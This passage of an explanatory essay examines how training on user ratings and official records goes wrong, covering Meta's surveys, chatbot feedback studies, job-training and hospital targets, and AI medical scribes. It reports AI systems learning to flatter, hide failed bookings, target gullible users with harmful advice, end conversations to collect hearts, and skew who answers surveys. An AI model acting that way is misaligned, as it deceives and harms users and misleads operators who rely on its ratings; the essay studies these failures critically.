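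Mosseri's objection also has some merit. The question about sexual advances didn't define them, only 67.5 percent of respondents finished the survey, and people may misremember whether something happened within the last seven days. Those problems make it risky to treat 19 percent as an exact rate, but they matter less when a company compares two groups that answered the same question, unless the product changes how people answer. Instagram had used BEEF to compare ordinary users with a holdout group that didn't have its recent changes. The ordinary users reported seeing less upsetting violence and having less trouble posting, but were more worried about how Instagram used their data. The company also asks users whether they find particular videos entertaining and predicts their answers for ranking, so it evidently trusts some self-reports enough to act on them.

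The dispute reached several courts in 2026. In March, New Mexico jurors decided that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). In August, the judge fined the company a further $567 million, and Meta said it would appeal. The same month, Béjar testified for four other states at a trial in Oakland, California. He told jurors that Meta focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this hurt their mental well-being (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety.

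The Oakland trial ended early, on August 26, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that an independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents. The auditor could therefore compare what teenagers report with what the company counts, but the audit reports will apparently be confidential. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta promises to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, but does not specify whether it will ask teenagers or review posts. The settlement also hides like counts from teenagers by default. In Instagram's own test, hiding them slightly changed one narrow measure and left well-being unchanged.

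### Project Mercury and the effect of expectations

In a 2020 study code-named Project Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes internal documents that US school districts obtained in a lawsuit. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then shut down the research instead of publishing it.

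Stone responded that the participants already believed Facebook was bad for them and so "felt better when they stopped using it". He said the same was true of earlier deactivation studies, and that the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform", according to the news site Firstpost. He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on cherry-picked quotes.

Participants' expectations are a weakness of these studies. In a drug trial, researchers can give the comparison group a placebo so that nobody knows who is getting the drug, but people always know whether they have quit Facebook. If they expect to feel better, some of the improvement they report may come from that expectation. Random assignment doesn't remove this effect, since only one group has quit, and neither does a larger sample. The early jump in self-rated health among Oregon's lottery winners may have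 had a similar cause.

Still, Stone's conclusion is too strong. Expectations could have inflated a real effect as easily as created a false one. Researchers could ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether only those who think Facebook is bad for them improve, but the result would still be ambiguous, because those people may be right. If Meta doubted the finding, it had a good reason to run a better study.

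Unannounced changes to a feed largely avoid the problem, because users don't know which version they have. Expectations therefore can't easily explain Facebook's null result for well-being in 2018. But reordering posts is a much milder change than giving up Facebook, so that result doesn't contradict Mercury. An operator comparing two versions of an assistant can get the same protection by not telling users which one they have, but this won't work for comparing the assistant with no assistant.

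The wider argument about harm now draws on more than deactivation studies. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, present seven lines of evidence that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations. Expectations are a less plausible explanation for several kinds of evidence than for one study, although any evidence based on self-reports is open to Stone's objection. The August settlement did not resolve the school districts' claims against Meta, so the lawsuit that revealed Mercury continued.

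## What goes wrong when a chatbot is trained on users' own reports

A recommender system chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply for each user, often with access to information about that user. The same user then rates the reply. Training can therefore raise the rating in many more ways, including some that don't help the user.

### Five ways to raise a rating without helping

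For the job-search assistant, they might look like this:

1. Please the person. The assistant praises a weak CV and the user gives it five stars.
2. Hide failures. It tells the user that it has sent an application when the employer's website had returned an error.
3. Change the standard the person judges by. It convinces the user that six months without an interview is normal, so poor help seems good.
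4. Single out people who are easy to win over. It flatters users who respond to flattery and gives everyone else honest advice.
5. Influence who answers. It reminds users who found work to fill in the survey and lets the others drift away.

All five are inflation in the sense of the earlier help-and-inflation model, and training can produce them without anyone intending it.

An assistant can raise its score by influencing which users answer the survey, even if every answer is true. Suppose 40 of 100 users find work, and 60 percent of both the successful and the unsuccessful users answer. The measured success rate is then 40 percent, which is correct. If half of the unsuccessful users who would have answered lose interest and don't, 24 successful and 18 unsuccessful users remain, and the measured rate rises to 57 percent. The operator could count users who don't answer as failures, but then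 the assistant could raise its score by pestering successful users until they reply.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced most of these behaviors in a laboratory. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers used the best-rated and worst-rated conversations to train the model to write more replies like the best and fewer like the worst. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

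| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking help, with a booking tool that returned errors | Good news | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | A conversation in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
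| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, the model told a simulated transplant patient that missing a dose of anti-rejection medication wouldn't make much difference.

In these first tests every simulated user was exploitable, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model could read notes about each user's history, which contained clues to their character. It learned to give harmful replies to the 2 percent and to behave well with everyone else. In one comparison, the model received two identical messages from a chef who described shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When the notes portrayed him as independent,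 the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they portrayed him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him that his wife should be more submissive.

An operator could easily miss this. If someone reads 50 conversations chosen at random, the chance that none of them involves a user from the 2 percent is

0.98^50 ≈ 36 percent

Public tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either, because the model that targeted the 2 percent scored about the same on them as it had before training.

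Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, the harmful behavior in therapy conversations hardly decreased, but the model did better on the public tests. An operator who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the filter caught the lies and missed a subtler tactic. One simulated user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model trained on the filtered conversations agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. The user got no ticket but didn't complain, because the model had changed what the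 user wanted.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to write harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. Slightly more indulgent replies had probably earned slightly higher ratings, so training made the model more indulgent still. Letting the model reason privately before it answered wasn't much of a safeguard either. Its reasoning contained some signs of deliberate manipulation, but consisted mostly of arguments that the harmful advice was good for the user.

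The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward harmful replies, so the study can't show how many real people would do the same. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist and leave clues. The model could also hide a failed booking from users who weren't gullible, because no user could see the error message. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues involving real people, in which models learned from human ratings to convince people that wrong answers were right.

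Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them. A job-search assistant that remembers each user's circumstances between visits would have the kind of notes that the model in this study exploited.

Williams and colleagues also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai. A handful of cases can't establish the cause, but they are a reason not to dismiss the simulations.

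### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta has tried similar training with real users and a much milder reward. People using its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

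| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

People tend to add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. A goodbye was a sign that a conversation had gone well, but training taught the chatbot to say it to get hearts. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it said goodbye again after each new message.

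Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking (behavior that raises the reward without improving the replies) only in the aggressive version. But in their figures, goodbyes nearly tripled in the moderate version too, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A job-search assistant that stopped asking questions would give worse advice because it would know less about what the person wanted.

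A reward model's accuracy in predicting users' reactions is not evidence that those reactions track anything useful. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which Meta hadn't trained directly on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, and hearts did increase after training. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

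Some of the extra hearts may reflect a real improvement. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may well want a warmer tone. The fall in the helpfulness score also depends partly on how helpfulness was defined, since the score came from a model of paid raters' preferences, which may differ from users'.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered people. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

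Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked flattery, so the company had little evidence against the favorable ratings beyond a few testers' feeling that something was off. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B tests looked good. By August, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

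How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with and without them. Flattery may also begin earlier in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in models trained only on text, before any feedback, though the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models. An operator who ignores user ratings could therefore still end up with a flattering assistant. Rewarding those ratings adds a second problem, because any training that reduces flattery then has to counteract the reward. *Position* describes one way this happens, in which a model trained on labels that reward affirmation learns to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing.

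### When people approve of advice that doesn't help

These problems matter less if people can tell good help from bad. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that the person behaved badly in every one of these posts, but the models endorsed the person's behavior in 51 percent of them on average.

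The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. People whose model endorsed them felt about 25 percent more in the right afterward and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, were about 13 percent more inclined to use it again, and rated its replies higher in quality, so a developer who chose between the two models by user ratings would have launched the flattering one.

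Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so warning about flattery may not help people much if they don't recognize it. Disclosing that a reply came from an AI didn't protect people either. In another of the experiments, they rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

The study had no neutral model, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Its main outcomes are what people said they intended to do rather than what they did. Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so some participants may have been justified in thinking they were right. But the effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in disputes that Reddit users had already judged against them, which makes it hard to attribute the whole result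 to justified confidence.

Ratings of real conversations show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate case.

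In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Users who rate conversations are not a random sample, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. Someone who asks for a ready-made message to a landlord and gets one may be well served. But if an operator trained an assistant on these ratings, the assistant would take over more of its users' decisions, whether or not that was good for them.

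In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not.

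Those answers alone don't show that the advice helped, because among people who had talked about hobbies, those who followed the model's suggestions also scored about a point higher than those who hadn't. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, the groups that got personal advice scored slightly worse on it than the hobby group, and at the follow-up they scored no better.

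This doesn't prove that the advice was useless. One 20-minute conversation is a small intervention, good career advice can take longer than three weeks to help, and everyone in the trial talked to an AI. People inclined to follow advice may also be inclined to report feeling better. An operator needs a comparison group to tell whether a different assistant, or a chat about gardening, would have done as well.

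Familiarity may also affect ratings. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with an AI model every day for five days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed to them depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it used personal information about them. An operator comparing two versions of an assistant should therefore compare people who have used them for the same length of time.

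The same problem arises when students rate their teachers. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned students to professors in required courses and gave everyone in the same course the same exams. Professors whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get better ratings. But students of the highly rated professors tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. Carrell and West suggested that students were rewarding professors for good grades in the current course and punishing those who taught for deeper understanding.

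In that case the early exam results would also have misled the academy, even though they were official records from a common test. The ratings agreed with the exam results, but both were misleading. An operator who checks survey answers against a record from the same week can be misled in the same way.

### Why ask people at all?

For some outcomes, such as loneliness and pain, no measure is better than the person's own answer. An operator who stopped using self-reports would usually end up rewarding whatever institutions happen to record.

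There is also a moral argument for asking users. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Overriding users' ratings because an expert disagrees can be condescending. The Reddit voters in the conflict study were only giving their opinions, which a user could reasonably reject. Sharma and colleagues are wary of training AI models to promote a fixed set of good values, because they think people have to discover their values for themselves. They also acknowledge that users may give high ratings to conversations in which the chatbot makes decisions for them because they do want to hand some decisions over.

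Someone's opinion of an assistant deserves respect partly because it is their own. This is a good reason to ask users for their opinions, but a weaker reason to train on them. If training has selected replies for their effect on users' opinions, those opinions are partly a product of the assistant. Respecting users' judgment then means protecting it from the assistant as well as listening to it.

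An operator can treat self-reports as the outcome and still limit the assistant's influence on them. Besides having someone else send the survey, the operator can exclude from training any conversation in which the assistant mentions ratings, and examine the results separately for users who seem easily persuaded. Negative ratings may be more useful than positive ones. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so staff can use it to find failures to investigate. But if they reward the assistant for getting fewer negative ratings, it again has an incentive to hide failures.

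### What a delayed question can fix

Delaying the request for a rating lets people answer once they know how things turned out, which is also the idea behind training on hindsight feedback. The delay works well against some of the ways a chatbot can raise its ratings but does little about others.

| Way of raising the rating | What a delay fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Please the person | The brief good mood after a compliment | Lasting gratitude or attachment |
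| Hide failures | Failures the person discovers, such as a booking that doesn't exist | Failures that never come to light, such as a suitable vacancy the assistant didn't mention |
| Change the standard | Little, unless someone else challenges the new standard | Beliefs that last or grow stronger |
| Single out susceptible people | Cases where they come to regret what they did | Cases where they don't, and harm that disappears in an average |
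| Influence who answers | Nothing | More time for dissatisfied users to drop out |

Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then came back upset. They said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Asking them a week later would probably have caught many of these cases. In other conversations, people had come to believe in conspiracies or hidden surveillance after Claude agreed with them, and had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret. They might rate the assistant even higher after a month, once they had fitted more of their lives around the belief.

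The researchers could see regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it, so it was probably more common than they found. A survey would still miss mistakes people hadn't noticed, so an operator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's judgment, such as a record of what happened.

Delaying the survey helps least when the assistant influences who answers. In the UK retention trial, response rates fell with each survey, and people who had received bonuses were more likely to answer. An assistant that keeps in touch with satisfied users for months, while the others delete the app, could produce the same bias even if every answer is honest.

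## What goes wrong when the target is an official record

People have gamed official records for as long as budgets and careers have depended on them, and they rarely needed to forge anything. An operator who no longer trusts survey scores may still turn to these records, because flattery doesn't change what an employer reports to the tax authority.

| Route to a better record | How it might work with the job-search assistant | Is every entry still true? |
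|---|---|---|
| Choose whom to serve | The operator recruits people who would have found work anyway | Yes |
| Choose when to count them | The operator closes each case on the first day of a job | Yes |
| Relabel the case | The operator moves struggling users to a "not ready for work" category that doesn't count | Debatable |
| Write a fuller or more favorable entry | The assistant notes every health problem and gap in employment, so that an ordinary result looks impressive for such a difficult case | Often |
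| Push harm to where nobody keeps a record | The assistant steers users into jobs that raise this quarter's pay and ruin their health | Yes |

An inspector who only checked the entries for accuracy would miss most of this.

### How job-training centers chose the date

The best-studied example is the US job-training program tested in the JTPA trial, named after the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 600 local centers decided whom to admit and how to train them, and the federal government set numerical standards for the results. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) reports that a successful center could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its regular budget, though it couldn't use the money for staff bonuses. In the early years, the most important measure was the share of clients who had a job on the day the center closed their case.

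The centers chose that day. Under an earlier program, some had kept clients' cases open for two or three years after last seeing them, apparently to avoid reporting failures. The Department of Labor therefore required centers to close a case after 90 days without training services. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that if a client had a job on the last day of training, the center typically closed the case at once, before the client could lose the job. Otherwise it waited until the client found work or the 90 days ran out. Employment rates would have been 20 percent lower on average if centers had measured everyone's employment on the last day of training.

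Some of that difference was real, because some clients did find work during the 90 days. But a flexible date also makes unstable work look steady. Suppose ten clients each work one month in every three, at different times. On any fixed day, about three of them have a job. A center that can track each client for three months and close the case on a day when the client is employed will report all ten as employed.

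The centers' behavior at the end of the year is harder to defend as good casework. They usually had some unemployed clients whose cases were still open, and could choose which year's figures those clients would count in. Centers just above their standard tended to hold these cases over, while centers far above or hopelessly below it closed them, since a few more failures couldn't change the year's result. Courty and Marschke also found that the centers that timed cases most aggressively produced the smallest earnings gains per client. They think that timing cases used up resources meant for training. Another possibility is that poorly run centers had more failures to hide.

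In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke asked administrators how they had responded, and nine of the eleven who answered said caseworkers now kept track of clients until the three months were up. One center phoned clients in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Other centers paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or urged employers to keep a client on until the follow-up check. The administrators said contact ended after the third month.

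Some of this help probably led to lasting jobs, so the new measure was an improvement. But staff still knew the date of the count. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring on a random date within a long window, so a center can score well only by keeping people in work throughout. An operator with payroll data could instead add up earnings over the whole period, as the UK's Restart Scheme did.

### Whom the centers served

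Critics of the standards worried most about "cream skimming", in which a center picks applicants who will do well with or without its help. Heckman and colleagues cite an estimate from Tennessee that the share of clients placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7 to 61.6 percent if eligible people had joined at random. The centers weren't responsible for all of that gap, since many of the least educated people had never heard of the program. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favored applicants with poor earnings prospects, even though the standards encouraged the opposite, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest. Screening software trained on placement rates wouldn't favor the neediest unless the operator added that goal to the reward.

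Picking stronger applicants may be unfair, but in this program it wasn't especially wasteful. Among women, the estimated gain was zero for the lowest-earning fifth and roughly $800 over 18 months for most of the rest. These figures assume that the program didn't change how people ranked by earnings.

A bigger problem was that the standards counted jobs, when the aim was to improve people's prospects. Someone who would have found the same job without training counted as a success. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, tested whether good scores were still associated with large gains. Nobody can observe one person's gain directly, so they divided the people in the JTPA trial into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as schooling, welfare receipt and training center. They used random assignment to estimate the program's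 effect in each subgroup, then checked whether the subgroups with the best short-run results had also gained the most after 18 and 30 months.

The relationship between the short-run measures and earnings gains was negative in 15 of 16 comparisons for women and 5 of 16 for men. For example, in subgroups where women's hourly wage on leaving the program was a dollar higher, the program had raised their earnings over 18 months by $578 less. No short-run measure explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains. Most of the relationships were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and estimates for small subgroups are so noisy that even a good measure would have predicted them poorly. But a center that chose its clients by these measures had no good reason to expect larger gains. The study can't show whether the standards also made staff work harder, which might have helped everyone.

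These official results also depended partly on self-reports. In most states, program staff phoned former clients to find out who was working, so the staff were collecting the data used to judge them.

Tying more of the payment to results doesn't necessarily fix this. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job programs that moved from partly to fully results-based payment. Providers selected clients and gamed the contracts in other ways, but this had little effect on the programs' outcomes. Fully results-based payment seemed to get more of the easily employable clients into jobs, but those jobs didn't last any longer.

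### The four-hour target in English hospitals

In 2001 the English health service began rating its hospital organizations from zero to three stars, and chief executives risked losing their jobs over a bad rating. A key target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. In 2002, 23 percent of patients stayed longer. By the spring of 2004, the official figure was 5.3 percent.

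*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares hospitals' official figures for 2004/05 with an independent survey of patients. Officially, 96 percent of patients waited four hours or less, but only 77 percent of those surveyed said they had.

The gap doesn't prove that anyone falsified the times, because patients may misjudge a long wait and the two sources may have timed different things. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so a patient's wait could begin well before the official one. A related target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient they had admitted. Some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

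Other tactics worked only during the measurement period. *Need good results?* (Smith, 2003) discusses a doctors' survey showing that hospitals had put extra resources into emergency departments during the week of the performance tests. According to Bevan and Hood, hospitals also canceled operations scheduled for that week.

Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a third of the services, inspectors found evidence that someone had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. The services also had some freedom over which calls to label life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls given that label ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Differences between patients in different areas are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

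The worst harm was to patients whose care the target didn't cover. Eye services in Bristol met a target for new appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Still, the target did some good. The share of surveyed patients who reported less than four hours rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent two years later, and national auditors found that patients had become more satisfied even though departments were busier. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, cite spot checks of 55 organizations, which found that reporting errors didn't undermine the national trends. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. But a hospital could meet the target by treating people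 faster, neglecting something else, following the rule in a way that defeated its purpose or reporting false times, and the official figure alone couldn't show which.

### Signs of gaming in the records themselves

Besides patient surveys, the recorded times themselves can also reveal gaming. New Zealand introduced a similar target in 2009, with a limit of six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) looked for suspicious patterns in the times that four hospitals had recorded. Without gaming, about one in ten patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes should have a time of exactly 360 minutes, which just meets the target. At one hospital, the share peaked at 24 percent.

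They also measured how many admitted patients left the department in the last 15 minutes before the deadline, compared with the 15 minutes on either side. If 9 percent left in that last quarter of an hour, 4 percent in the one before it and 2 percent in the one after, the spike is

9 − (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 percentage points

In 2009 only one of the four hospitals had a spike, and it was small. By 2012 three had spikes of about 4 points and the fourth had a spike of more than 8.

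Gaming increased after the hospitals had made their real improvements, which fits the usual pattern of Goodhart's law. It also became easier as hospitals opened or expanded short-stay units, where they could send patients about to exceed six hours. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the highest levels of gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to frontline staff's motives.

An operator whose payment depends on users earning above some threshold could run the same kind of test by checking whether suspiciously many users end up just above it. This catches only clumsy gaming, because an AI system trained to meet the threshold and avoid spikes might learn to spread the results out.

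### How AI scribes write medical records

In these cases, people decided what went into the record. In US health care, AI systems now write part of it.

An *ambient scribe* is software that records the conversation at a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the agency that audits the US government for Congress, describes how these notes lead to payment. The clinician reviews the draft, and a medical coder then turns it and other documents into standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services provided. The insurer pays according to those codes. Many coders already use AI tools that suggest codes, and newer tools may assign them without a human coder. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

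Doctors have good reasons to want an AI scribe. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* describes a study of 263 clinicians in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with one. But vendors now also advertise higher revenue. Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026) cites a study in which adopting a scribe was associated with the equivalent of $3,044 more in annual revenue per physician.

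Better notes can increase revenue because insurers pay for most hospital stays by category. A stay with complications falls into a higher-paid category than the same stay without them, and a single extra diagnosis can move it there. If a doctor mentions a condition aloud but would not have written it down, a scribe that adds it to the notes can raise the bill.

### Anemia after childbirth

In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers to look for diagnoses that had increased without a matching increase in treatment. One of their examples is anemia caused by blood loss, which doctors sometimes treat with a transfusion. They divided hospitals according to whether this diagnosis had increased by more than 30 percent among maternity patients.

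| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals initially gave one transfusion for every five anemia diagnoses. As diagnoses increased, they gave only about one extra transfusion for every 21 extra diagnoses. The newly recorded cases were therefore either much milder or not really anemia.

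Shawn Stack, of a professional association for hospital finance staff, argues for the first explanation in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Doctors treat many cases of anemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. AI tools may also be finding conditions that doctors used to leave out of the record. The fast-growing hospitals started at 4.0 percent, half the rate of the others, so some of the increase could well be catching up. But catching up doesn't explain why they rose well past the other hospitals' 8.2 percent.

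The grouping of hospitals exaggerates the contrast, though. The researchers sorted them by growth in the diagnosis and then compared the groups on that same growth, so one line had to be steeper than the other.

The evidence of wrong diagnoses is stronger at one hospital system, where the share of maternity admissions with this anemia code rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. An insurer audited patients' charts there and found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria. The insurer used its own obstetrician for the audit. The system was also one of the biggest outliers in the country, so the audit can't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

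### Whether AI caused the increase

US doctors assign each office visit a code for its complexity, and more complex visits pay more. Trilliant Health, a health data company, examined six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of their visits coded in the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80 percent.

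The study had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and it began several years before most doctors had access to a scribe. Complex codes also became more common across the country during this period. In 2021 the coding rules began to put less weight on the patient's history and physical examination and more on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the length of the visit.

Trilliant Health thinks fraud is unlikely because it would take something like a conspiracy between unrelated health systems or their software suppliers. Fraud may be rare, but codes can drift upward across the country without any conspiracy, because hospitals all earn more from higher codes and so have a reason to keep whichever software produces them.

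Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Insurers save money if they can show that hospitals' bills are too high. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimates in its press release *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* that about $2.3 billion in spending may be tied to aggressive coding with AI. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated. It argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals and that coding guidelines have changed. It also points out that insurers themselves benefit from exaggerated diagnoses, because Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members.

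The hospitals' explanations are reasonable for the overall trend but not for the anemia figures. An aging population can't explain why anemia diagnoses after childbirth tripled in three years at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

The evidence that AI was responsible is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues link AI to the increase only by timing, and they cite earlier research in which hospitals' codes for serious complications increased from 2012 to 2016 without patients becoming sicker. Researchers could isolate the effect of AI by randomly giving scribes to some clinicians, then having independent doctors compare the resulting codes with recordings of the visits.

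### Training on labels that change

The change in the codes is a problem for anyone who trains an AI system on these records, regardless of who caused it. After the 2021 rule change, the same conversation between a doctor and patient could receive a different code than it would have in 2020. A model trained on the older records to recognize complex visits has learned a rule that no longer applies. Likewise, an operator who compared patients' records before and after launching a health assistant in 2021 would have credited or blamed the assistant for a change caused by the new coding rules.

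Comparing two randomly assigned groups over the same months removes this error, unless the assistant changes what doctors write down. An assistant that helped patients list their symptoms before an appointment would probably lead doctors to record more diagnoses, as Medicaid coverage did in Oregon. A reward that penalized diagnoses would then train the assistant to stop helping.

Fuller records can also make results look better than they are, because evaluators usually adjust for how sick the patients were. Suppose 2 of a hospital's 100 patients die, and evaluators predicted 2 deaths from the conditions in the patients' records. If more detailed notes raise the prediction to 2.5, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths falls from 1 to 0.8. The hospital appears to have reduced deaths by 20 percent, even though the same number of patients died.

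### When a system can write its own reward

The job-search assistant had no contact with payroll departments, so it couldn't influence the payroll record. A scribe can influence the payment because it drafts the document that determines it.

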